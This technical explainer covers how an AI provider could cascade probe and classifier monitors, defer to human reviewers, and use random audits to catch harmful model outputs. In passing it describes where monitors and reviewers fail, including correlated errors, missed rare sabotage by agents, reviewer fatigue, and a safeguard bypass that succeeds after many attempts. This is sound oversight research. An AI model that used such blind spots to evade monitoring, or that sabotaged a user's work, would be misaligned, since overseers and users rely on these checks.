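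Some of this agreement may not reflect real mistakes. If the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out, every model that applied the criteria literally would look wrong in the same places. Grading essays also differs from looking for harm. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a second monitor will correct the first just because it is larger and works differently.

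Choosing a second monitor from another developer may not do much to keep it from repeating the first one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer make more similar mistakes than models from different developers. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that when models judge which of two answers people would prefer, their mistakes are about equally correlated whether or not they share a developer. Using more capable models may not help either, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, and harder questions explained little of the trend.

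Combining monitors that use different evidence seems more promising. On about 7,000 exchanges from attempts to get past Claude's safeguards, scores from Anthropic's probe and a text classifier were less correlated than scores from two text classifiers. Combining the probe with a text classifier also worked better than combining the two text classifiers, although the researchers chose the weights using the test data.

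In the final system, the second stage doesn't simply replace the probe's score. It combines the two monitors' scores before the sigmoid function turns them into probabilities:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe's score is 6 and the classifier's is −2, their weighted total is 2.4, which converts to a risk score of 0.92. Converting each score to a probability first and then taking the weighted average would give only 0.60. Combining the scores before conversion lets a very confident monitor outweigh one that is mildly confident in the opposite direction, which helps when only one of them can detect the problem.

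### Highest risk or greatest doubt?

The probe in the example forwards the outputs with the highest risk scores. Many cascades instead forward the cases where the first monitor's score is least certain, since a second score seems most useful there. McKenzie and colleagues did this with their probe for high-stakes conversations. They scored all the texts and sent the k% with scores closest to the median to a language model. They averaged the two scores for those texts and kept the probe's score for the rest.

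They chose texts with scores around the median because their probe was poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.5 didn't necessarily indicate uncertainty. They also tried passing on the texts with the highest or lowest scores, and using either the maximum of the probe's and language model's scores or the language model's score alone. Passing on the texts with middle scores and averaging the two models' scores gave the most consistent results. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the second stage, the cascade performed as well using Llama on 40% of the texts as Llama alone did on all of them.

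The cascade sometimes did better than either the probe or the language model alone, even when the language model was worse than the probe. This suggests that the two made different mistakes, which is necessary for averaging to help. But adding a prompted 1-billion-parameter Gemma model made the results much worse than using the probe alone.

Google's cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks also passes on doubtful cases, but it uses two thresholds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a rule that classifies a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and harmful if it is above the upper one, and sends anything in between to a language model. When the cascade sent roughly 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its weighted error was lower than the probe's or Flash's alone. A cascade could also beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

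The error bars overlap at most settings, so these gains are uncertain. Consulting the language model beyond a certain point increased the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which costs more than Flash, was a worse second stage at every level of spending.

The median rule would fail badly on the provider's traffic. Half of the texts in McKenzie and colleagues' tests were high-stakes, so the median fell roughly where the scores of high-stakes and low-stakes texts overlapped. When only 1 output in 100,000 is harmful, the median output is harmless. If 90 of each day's 100 harmful outputs are in the top 1% of scores and the other 10 are spread evenly over the rest, the middle 1% contains about one harmful output every ten days. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using the median rule in a deployed system.

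A doubtful case is worth passing on only if the second monitor could change what happens to it. Let p be an output's calibrated risk after the first monitor, p′ its risk after the second, and c the lowest risk that still earns a review. If all harms and review times are equal, the value of a second opinion is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(p'-c,\,0)\big]-\max(p-c,\,0)$$

Suppose the review cutoff, c, is 0.05. One output has a risk of 0.5, and the second monitor would move it to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. Reviewers would read it either way, so the second opinion has no value, even though 0.5 is the most uncertain estimate the first monitor can give. Another output has a risk of 0.01, with a 10% chance of rising to 0.1 and a 90% chance of falling to zero. A second opinion on that output is worth 0.1 × (0.1 − 0.05) = 0.005. For 1,000 such outputs, the second monitor would pick out 100 for review,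 and 10 of them would be harmful. Reviewers would find 5 harmful outputs in 100 at the cutoff.

### Probes that compute more for harder cases

A cascade can also run inside a single probe. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with an ordinary linear probe on the average activations z of a prompt, then add terms that capture how the activations act in combination:

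$$P_n(z) = w_0 + w^\top z + \sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lambda_{k,r}\,\big(u_{k,r}^\top z\big)^k$$

The researchers call this a truncated polynomial classifier. With n = 1, it is the linear probe. The second-order term can detect pairs of activations that are informative only when both are high, and later terms involve larger combinations. Training fits the linear part first, freezes it, and then fits one new term at a time, so the classifier works when cut off after any term.

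After each term, the classifier turns its running total into a risk score and stops if the score is below τ or above 1 − τ. With τ = 0.1, it stops after the linear term for a prompt that scores 0.03, but computes the second-order term for one that scores 0.4. On Gemma 3 27B, this method often did about as well as computing all five orders for every prompt, while using only slightly more weights on average than a linear probe.

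The gains over a linear probe were small. Oldfield and colleagues report F1, a combined measure of precision and recall with a maximum of 100, on a test set of 1,700 prompts. The full classifier raised F1 from 88.0 to 88.9 on Gemma 3 27B, from 86.7 to 88.1 on gpt-oss-20b and from 83.2 to 84.5 on Llama-3.2-3B. The difference on Qwen3-30B was less than 0.1. More computation didn't always help, and the tests covered only harmful prompts, not the models' responses.

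Stopping early would save the provider almost no compute. With the paper's settings, the four extra terms for Gemma 3 27B take about 2.8 million operations per prompt, because the classifier works on the average activations rather than on each token. One chip could compute them for all 10 million outputs in about 0.03 seconds. The provider might as well compute every term for every output, which would also recheck harmful prompts that the linear part confidently classifies as harmless. The stopping rule never rechecks those.

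### Delegation value

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, base the decision on how much the second monitor would improve the verdict, instead of on the first monitor's doubt. They call the second monitor the expert, although in their tests it is a language model. For a text x with correct label y, the delegation value is

$$v(x,y)=P_{\text{expert}}(y\mid x)-P_{\text{probe}}(y\mid x)$$

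This is the probability the expert gives the correct label minus the probability the probe gives it. It is positive if replacing the probe's score with the expert's would make the score more accurate, and negative if it would make the score less accurate.

Two of the paper's examples show how delegation value differs from the probe's uncertainty. The first is a radiology report on a wrist, labelled low-stakes. The probe correctly gave it a risk of 0.05, but the expert gave it nearly 1, so its delegation value was −0.95. The median rule ranked it 24th out of 128 texts, high enough to send it to the expert when 20% of texts were to be passed on. The second is a conversation about damaging someone's car, labelled high-stakes. The probe was confident but wrong and the expert was right, so its delegation value was +1.00. The median rule ranked it 100th, so the probe's wrong answer stood.

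Nobody can calculate the delegation value, v, of a new output, because it depends on the correct label and on a verdict the expert hasn't given yet. Pona and colleagues therefore train a second probe to predict v from the same activations. They run both monitors on labelled examples, calculate v for each example, and train the probe to minimise the squared error of its predictions. The cascade calls the expert if the predicted value for a new text is above a threshold. It can decide on each text as it arrives, whereas the median rule has to wait for a batch.

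They tested the method on four of McKenzie and colleagues' datasets, using probes on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and Gemma-3-27B as the expert. With a budget for sending 35% of texts to the expert, the method beat the median rule by 4.0 AUROC points and 2.8 percentage points of accuracy. Most of this improvement came from choosing better cases, as the gains were still 3.8 and 2.8 points when they kept the fixed quota and changed only the ranking. The method also kept its advantage at low and moderate budgets when both methods combined scores in the same way.

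The second probe's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the true delegation values, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. Even so, this rough estimate of where the expert would help was evidently more useful than the distance from the median.

### A threshold with a guarantee

The threshold determines how often the cascade calls the expert. If the provider picks a threshold that sent 35% of a sample to the expert, the true share could easily be higher. Pona and colleagues use a method called Learn-then-Test, which treats each possible threshold as a hypothesis to test.

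For each threshold, the method starts from the assumption that it passes on more than the allowed share α of texts. It then counts how many of n calibration texts the threshold passes on. If the count is k, the method calculates the chance of seeing k or fewer when the true share is exactly α:

$$p = \Pr\big(\text{Binomial}(n,\alpha)\le k\big)$$

If this chance is at most δ, the method rejects the assumption and certifies the threshold. Pona and colleagues set δ to 10% and had about 555 texts for these tests. For a 35% limit, the method could certify a threshold only if that threshold sent at most about 179 of the texts, or 32%, to the costlier monitor. The gap of three percentage points allows for chance variation in the sample.

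Before testing, the method discards thresholds that call the expert more often without improving the results, so the final choice may leave part of the budget unused. It tests the remaining thresholds in a fixed order, from strict to loose, and stops at the first failure. This keeps the overall chance of certifying a bad threshold below δ, however many it tests. It then picks the certified threshold that gave the best results on separate data.

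The guarantee applies to the long-run share of texts the cascade passes on. There is at most a 10% chance that the calibration sample will produce a threshold that puts this share over the limit. The share could still exceed the limit on any one day, and the guarantee doesn't cover how many harmful outputs the cascade finds. When the researchers repeated the calibration 500 times with a 30% limit, the share on new texts exceeded the limit in 3% of trials with the strong expert.

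The method can also guarantee a minimum accuracy while calling the expert as little as possible. With a target of 80%, accuracy on new texts fell short in 5.6% of trials, compared with 43.6% for thresholds chosen only because they met the target on the calibration data. But the certified thresholds called the expert on 45% of texts on average, compared with 21% for the simpler approach, and in a third of trials the method couldn't certify any threshold.

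### When the expert is worse than the probe

Pona and colleagues also tried a weak expert, the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model that supplied the activations. It did worse overall than the probe when it judged the texts directly, and the average delegation value was negative on all four datasets.

A rule that has to use its whole budget does badly when the expert is worse than the probe. If the expert's score replaces the probe's, a budget of 100% means discarding all of the probe's verdicts. Averaging the two scores limits the damage, but the provider still pays for expert calls that don't help.

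The delegation-value rule identified some texts where the weak expert was better. With a 20% budget, the texts it sent to the expert had a positive average value on every dataset, though on a set of medical reports this held for only two of the three random starting points. The medical reports the median rule sent had an average value of −0.23. With an 80% budget, the median rule sent 80% of texts to the expert, while the delegation-value rule sent only about 35% and had higher AUROC and accuracy.

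Human reviewers can also lack the expertise to judge some cases. For example, a rule based on the monitor's uncertainty would keep sending them technical chemistry questions even if they couldn't judge them.

### Learning to defer

Research on handing decisions to people started from much the same problem. The older approach, called rejection learning, applies a fixed penalty c to every case the classifier declines to decide, so the classifier should decide a case only if its confidence is at least 1 − c. This ignores that the person may be better at some cases than others.

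*Predict Responsibly* (2017) introduces learning to defer, in which a classifier adapts to the strengths and weaknesses of the decision-maker who takes over the cases it hands off. In the paper's experiments, learning to defer was more accurate than rejection learning at every handoff rate, and the best combinations of classifier and decision-maker outperformed both the decision-maker alone and an ordinary classifier.

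Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the ideal rule when all mistakes are equally bad. Let η be the probability of the most likely label for a case x, and let M be the expert's verdict. The classifier should defer when

$$\eta(x)\le \Pr(M=Y\mid x)$$

The monitor should defer to the expert if the expert is at least as likely to be right. If both give definite verdicts instead of probabilities, the average delegation value for case x is the expert's chance of being right minus the monitor's.

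Experts also cost money, and *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) includes a fixed charge β for each consultation. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the classifier should defer only if the expert's chance of being right exceeds its own by at least β. Suppose a reviewer is right 95% of the time on some type of case and the monitor 90%. Deferring is worthwhile at a charge of 0.03 but not at 0.10.

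Mozannar and Sontag also argue that developers should train the classifier and the deferral rule together. Suppose a simple classifier can learn to judge scams or malware but not both, and the reviewers are excellent at malware. A classifier trained to handle both may be mediocre at each. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can specialise in scams and leave malware to the reviewers. In 200 simulations of this kind of problem, joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training a classifier separately and comparing its confidence with an estimate of the expert's.

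### Would this work with human reviewers?

One of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments used real people's judgements, though of ordinary photographs. Crowdworkers had sorted 10,000 small images into ten categories, and the researchers used their answers to simulate an average annotator, who was right 95.2% of the time. Only 5,000 of those images were available for training a model to predict the annotator's mistakes. The researchers then applied that model to 50,000 images the crowdworkers had not sorted.

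Together, the classifier and annotator were right 96.3% of the time, and the annotator had to judge only about half the images. Comparing separate confidence estimates gave 95.1% accuracy, no better than the annotator alone. A provider could train a similar model on its reviewers' past mistakes, but it would need an independent way to know when the reviewers were wrong.

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* is less like human review because its expert is a language model, which can judge any number of training examples. Its second probe needed expert verdicts on 1,380 texts. At 500 reviews a day, people would need almost three days to supply them, and would have to repeat the work whenever a model update made the probe unreliable.

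Pona and colleagues also tested much larger budgets than the provider has. Their smallest was 5% of texts, which would be 500,000 of the provider's outputs a day, a thousand times more than its reviewers can read. Their test sets were half high-stakes, so improving the verdict on an average text was a reasonable goal. In the provider's traffic, nearly all the possible improvements would be to the scores of harmless outputs, such as lowering one from 0.3 to 0.1 when nobody would read the output at either score. Delegation value also counts a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad when the errors are the same size. The provider could weight them by the harm each causes before training the second probe.

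The limit on the share of outputs the cascade passes on would be easy to certify because counting outputs requires no labels. With 100,000 recent outputs, a threshold that passed on no more than about 960 would meet a 1% limit with 90% confidence. But because the limit is on the share, reviewers could still get twice as much work if traffic doubled.

The guarantee also assumes that new texts are independent draws from the same source as the calibration texts. A new model, a popular new tool or one user running the same agent thousands of times would break that assumption. Recalibrating often would help with gradual changes, but not with a surge that ends before anyone has collected new calibration data.

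The provider would have to guarantee the first stage's recall, which is the share of harmful outputs it sends on to the second stage. A guarantee of accuracy would be no use, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time. Measuring recall takes labelled harmful outputs. To be 95% confident that the first stage misses fewer than 10% of harmful outputs, the provider would need at least 29 independent examples, and the first stage would have to send on all of them. Cases that reviewers found through the same probe wouldn't count, because the probe had already sent them on.

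Combining a monitor with people can also make the results less fair. Mozannar and Sontag tested classifiers for offensive tweets and measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged than other tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 points for a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups. It rose to 45 points when a rule based on confidence decided whether the classifier or the reviewer judged each tweet.

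The provider would probably find delegation value most useful for deciding which outputs the probe should pass to the language model, where each call takes a fraction of a second of chip time and the model can check a few percent of traffic. Its reviewers could then use the combined scores to choose the outputs with the highest value per minute of review.

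## How well do people judge what the monitors send them?

The provider's reviewers are in effect the last stage of the cascade, with their own recall and false-positive rate. Suppose a two-stage cascade sends them 81 harmful outputs and 400 harmless ones a day. If they recognise 60% of the harmful ones, they will find about 49 and clear the other 32. Clearing a harmful output can be worse than never reading it, because the provider may train its next monitor on the wrong verdict.

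### People miss what they seldom see

Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for a target. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, the searchers missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target.

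Experts at work also seem to miss more when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the cases the radiologists saw in that time were cancers, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a test, but Evans and colleagues doubt that people try harder in a test than with real patients.

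People can also miss a rare kind of target while catching more common ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Good monitors therefore help reviewers both by finding more harmful outputs and by making them less rare in the queue. About one output in six in the cascade's queue is harmful. If the second monitor repeated many of the first one's mistakes, only about one in 50 would be harmful, and reviewers would probably miss a larger share of the harmful ones. Even when one in six is harmful, an agent sabotaging its own task might appear only once a month, and reviewers could overlook it while catching nearly all the scams.

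These experiments used images, and it isn't clear how far they apply to transcripts, which take minutes to read and require more reasoning. The effect also depends on feedback. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, people became more reluctant to report targets when they were rare, but only if they were told after each image whether they had been right. Without feedback, the effect disappeared and may have reversed slightly. Safety reviewers seldom get such feedback because, as *When experience does not promote expertise* points out about identity checks, nobody would need a human screener if the right answer were already known. So reviewers might overlook rare harms, or might start to see harm in borderline outputs.

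### How well people oversee agents

In the largest recent test, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. A research vendor ran the coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a dangerous command. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it allowed, so having them check everything it let through would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

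Dedicated reviewers would probably do better than the testers, who were in the middle of other work and didn't know what the study was measuring. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the classifier, and the comparison leaves out how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked.

People did better when checking an agent's work was part of the job, but they still missed most of the hidden errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch, and participants knew the checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

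Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed, so a provider can't rely on reviewers' confidence to decide which verdicts to check again. Time spent on the task was a better guide. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

In a fact-checking study, people were less accurate than an AI overall but more accurate when its confidence was low. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared crowdworkers with an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the majority vote for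 those sentences and the AI's ratings for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Caution can make up for some of what people miss. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent that operated websites were less likely to fall for manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. A safety team could do the same, but each unnecessary stop would interrupt someone's legitimate work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that studies of oversight mostly use controlled, artificial checking tasks, so recall could be quite different from any of these figures when professional reviewers read long agent transcripts.

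### Trusting the monitor too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong, while very experienced radiologists dropped from 82% to 46%.

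Every output in the main queue has a high score, so a reviewer who sees the scores and trusts the monitor will confirm its false alarms and perhaps close innocent users' accounts. If the provider also audits some outputs at random, most of them will have low scores, and that reviewer will also clear the harmful ones the monitor missed.

Alarm fatigue works in the opposite direction, because people who hear too many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding. According to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, devices in adult intensive care units raise about 820 alarms per patient per day, and more than 80% need no action. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two possible causes: having too much to process, and getting used to the same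 alert. A smaller queue would give reviewers less to process, and grouping identical flags would reduce repetition.

This kind of fatigue appeared in Anthropic's experiment, where testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. If ten people shared the provider's 500 daily reviews, each would do 50 a day. Reading a transcript is more absorbing than approving a command, so the decline might be slower. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends rotating overseers and adding deliberate points of friction to keep them attentive, but both would take some review time.

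### A second reader or another output?

If each reader recognises a harmful output with probability d and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one of two readers recognises it is

$$1-(1-d)^2$$

If each reader has a probability d = 0.6 of recognizing a harmful output, two readers together find 84% of the harmful outputs they read. But the provider's 500 reviews then cover only 250 outputs. If every output in the queue has a 0.2 probability of being harmful, reviewers find 60 harmful outputs when one person reads each output (500 × 0.2 × 0.6) and 42 when two people do (250 × 0.2 × 0.84).

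A second reading makes more sense when the next outputs in the queue are much less risky. It also needs to cover only the outputs that the first reader cleared. If an output had risk p before the first reading, and reviewers never mistake harmless outputs for harmful ones, its risk after being cleared is

$$p'=\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

An output with a risk of 0.5 still has a risk of about 0.29 after one reader clears it. If harms and review times are equal, a second reading of it is worth more than a first reading of any output with a risk below 0.29. The provider can therefore return cleared outputs to the queue with their new risk and rank them with everything else by value per minute.

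The 84% is probably too high, because readers tend to miss the same things. A majority vote of about five of Jain and colleagues' raters was right 80.6% of the time, but five raters who were each right 75.1% of the time, and whose errors were independent, would have reached about 90%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an earlier finding that when one searcher misses a rare target, a second usually misses it too. If the second reader caught only a fifth of what the first missed, the pair would find 68% of harmful outputs instead of 84%.

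A second reader can also prevent wrongful penalties by checking a verdict before the provider closes an account. This needs far fewer reviews, since the second reader checks only outputs that the first judged harmful.

### Planting known cases

The provider can measure its reviewers' recall by adding outputs it already knows to be harmful to the queue. If it adds 10 a day, or 2% of the review budget, it will have 100 results after ten days. If reviewers catch 60 of them, their true recall on cases like these is probably between 50% and 70%. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a similar test for people who approve agents' actions. The test uses harmless but materially wrong proposals, which software blocks before they take effect.

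The planted cases have to look real. Evans and colleagues gave theirs fictitious names and records, and no radiologist reported recognising one in the clinic. Even realistic cases measure recall only for the kinds of harm the provider knows about.

Planting more cases might also raise recall by making harmful outputs less rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. The only one that worked was a burst of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

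Suppose 10 of the 500 outputs reviewers read are harmful, all 500 look equally risky, and reviewers miss harmful outputs at roughly the rates in the 2005 visual search experiment. Planted cases then have this effect:

| Planted cases | Real outputs read | Harmful ones among them | Assumed miss rate | Harmful ones found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 10.0 | 30% | 7.0 |
| 41 | 459 | 9.2 | 16% | 7.7 |
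| 245 | 255 | 5.1 | 7% | 4.7 |

A few planted cases might be worth the time they take to review, but filling half the queue with them would do more harm than good. Even the small gain from a few could come from reviewers flagging more of everything. Chen and Howe compared having two readers per image with having one and using the time saved to show planted targets. In their more realistic experiment, which used simulated tumours, planting raised both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

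### What the reviewer should see first

Another remedy is to hide the monitor's score until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that deciding before seeing an AI's advice can reduce over-reliance. If the extra step added one minute to a five-minute review, the same staff could do about 417 reviews a day instead of 500. Reviewers would also still know that a monitor had flagged the output, unless the queue included some outputs chosen at random. How much this would improve safety reviewers' accuracy is unknown.

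The provider could instead show the evidence and leave out the verdict. Jain and colleagues tried nine forms of AI assistance on the 280 sentences their AI found hardest. Raters working alone were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy from 71% to as much as 86% when the AI was right but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong, so there was no clear gain overall. Once the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full analysis, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were alone.

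For agents, the format of the summary also matters. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people judged answers from a web-browsing agent. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary that included citations, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. The tasks differed between formats, so the ranking is only suggestive.

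The researchers then linked the checklist to the relevant passages and screenshots and tested it on 12 new people. Accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% for the ordinary record, but the study was too small for this difference to mean much. Judgements took 5% less time, which would let the provider do about 26 more reviews a day. But people's average confidence in judgements where they missed an error rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. A summary with links can save time, but it may make reviewers less likely to look for harm that the summary leaves out.

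### Why busy reviewers mean long waits

The harm a review can prevent shrinks while an output waits. Suppose flagged outputs arrive at random times and reviews take t minutes on average, with a wide (exponential) spread. If a single reviewer is busy for a share u of the time, the average wait before a review starts is

$$\frac{t\,u}{1-u}$$

As u approaches 1, the wait grows without limit, because the reviewer has almost no spare time to clear the backlog after a busy spell. Several reviewers who share one queue do much better, but their waits also rise steeply. With reviews that average five minutes, the waits are:

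| Share of time reviewers are busy | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, ten reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| 90% | 45 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 95% | 95 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 8.3 hours | 48 minutes |

Suppose the harm that a review could prevent halves every 30 minutes an output waits. Ten reviewers who are busy 95% of the time could still prevent, on average, about 85% of the harm that immediate reviews could prevent. If they were busy 99% of the time, they would do about 4% more reviews, but that share would fall to about 48%, and they would prevent about 40% less harm in total.

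If more outputs arrive than people can read, the backlog keeps growing, and reviewers who read in order of arrival are always working on old cases. The provider should let low-value outputs drop out of the queue and move urgent ones to the front. Suppose urgent outputs take up 30% of a single reviewer's time and other outputs bring the total to 99%. The urgent outputs would wait about 7 minutes on average, and the rest would wait nearly 12 hours. The longer wait does little damage if those reviews only supply labels for the next monitor.

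## Why should some reviews be chosen at random?

Reviewers learn only about the outputs they read. If the provider sends them only the 500 highest-scoring of each day's 10 million outputs, nobody reads the rest. The rule for choosing which outputs get labeled therefore also determines which of the monitor's mistakes people can find. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose 60 of the day's 100 harmful outputs are scams, and in the other 40 an agent sabotages its user's work. The monitor gives the scams high scores and the sabotage low ones. Reviewers find all 60 scams and none of the sabotage. Every harmful output in the provider's records had a high score, so the monitor's recall appears to be 100%, but it is 60%.

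If the provider trains its next monitor only on reviewed outputs, the gap will recur, because those outputs include plenty of scams but no sabotage. If it also adds unreviewed outputs as harmless examples, because nearly all of them are harmless, it will mislabel the sabotage among them, and the next monitor will learn to score sabotage even lower.

The provider can't tell whether things are improving, either. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, use a simple identity to get from what a monitor flags to the true rate of harm:

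$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{\text{share flagged} \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Reviewing flagged outputs shows how many of them are harmful, but not the monitor's recall, which is the share of all harmful outputs that it flags. If reviewers used to find 60 harmful outputs a day and now find 30, the model may be producing half as many, or the monitor may be missing half of what it used to catch.

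Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, calculate how little such labels establish by themselves. If people read a share p of some group of outputs and find that a share μ of those are harmful, the harmful share of the whole group is

$$\theta = p\,\mu + (1-p)\,\nu$$

where ν is the harmful share of the unread outputs and could be anything from 0 to 1. For the provider, 60 finds in 500 reviews are compatible with any daily total from 60 to 9,999,560. Common sense excludes most of that range, but the reviews don't.

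A random audit does narrow it, because an output's chance of selection no longer depends on what the monitor made of it. (Random audits may also deter misuse, since no score guarantees that an output will escape review.)

### Weighting each find

Suppose the provider moves 100 of its 500 reviews to a random audit. People still read the top 400 outputs, and they also read 100 drawn at random from the remaining 9,999,600. They no longer set aside reviews for the outputs ranked 401 to 500, so they will probably miss any harmful ones there. If each of those 100 outputs had a 0.05 probability of being harmful, they would miss 5 harmful outputs a day on average.

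Each output outside the top 400 has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of selection, so a harmful one that turns up in the audit has to stand for about 100,000 outputs. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator applies this idea to any mixture of selection chances. Let p be the chance that output i gets a review, let y be 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let R be the set of outputs people read. The estimated number of harmful outputs is

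$$\hat H = \sum_{i \in R} \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

If reviewers read a harmful output with probability p and count it as 1/p when they do, it adds 1 to the estimated total on average. This holds even if the risk scores are useless. The provider only has to give every output some chance of review and record that chance. Reading only the 500 highest-scoring outputs fails because nearly every output then has no chance of review.

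An estimate that is right on average can still be far off on any particular day. Suppose the top 400 outputs include 55 harmful ones, and another 45 are elsewhere. The audit will find one of those 45 about once in six years. The estimate will be roughly 100,055 on that day and 55 on every other day. The long-run average is the correct 100, but a safety team couldn't use the daily estimates.

If the provider selects outputs independently, the variance of the estimate is

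$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat H) = \sum_i y_i \, \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

so nearly all the error comes from harmful outputs that had a tiny chance of review. Wang, Dong and colleagues note that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a relative error of 10% takes about 10 million random cases. At 500 reviews a day, that would take 55 years.

### What a clean sample rules out

Most random audits of the provider's traffic will find nothing, and it helps to know what nothing means. If a share θ of outputs is harmful, the chance that n random reviews all come back clean is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for θ gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves reasonably open:

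$$\theta_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Here is what it gives if the provider does 100 random reviews a day and never finds anything:

| Clean random reviews | Time needed | Upper limit on the harmful share | Harmful outputs a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 day | 3% | 300,000 |
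| 3,000 | 1 month | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 36,500 | 1 year | 0.008% | 820 |
| 300,000 | 8 years | 0.001% | 100 |

If reviewers find no harm in 100 randomly chosen outputs on the first day, the harmful share is probably below 3%, which could still mean almost 300,000 harmful outputs a day. This limit assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful output they read. If they recognise only 60%, the limit is 5%.

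Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives a hypothetical example in which a way around a model's safeguards fails thousands of times in a pre-release evaluation, then works after a million attempts in real use. This is unsurprising because, by the rule of three, the success rate could still be as high as 0.1% after 3,000 attempts without a success. At that rate, a million attempts would succeed about 1,000 times.

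Even a small random audit helps protect against large failures. Suppose a model update breaks the probe, and a new kind of spam that makes up 2% of traffic starts getting low scores. If the provider reviews 100 random messages a day, there is an 87% chance that the first day's sample includes at least one of these spam messages, so the provider would probably find out that day. An audit of this size can catch common harms that the monitor no longer detects, but it is too small to measure rare ones.

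### Dividing the sample among risk groups

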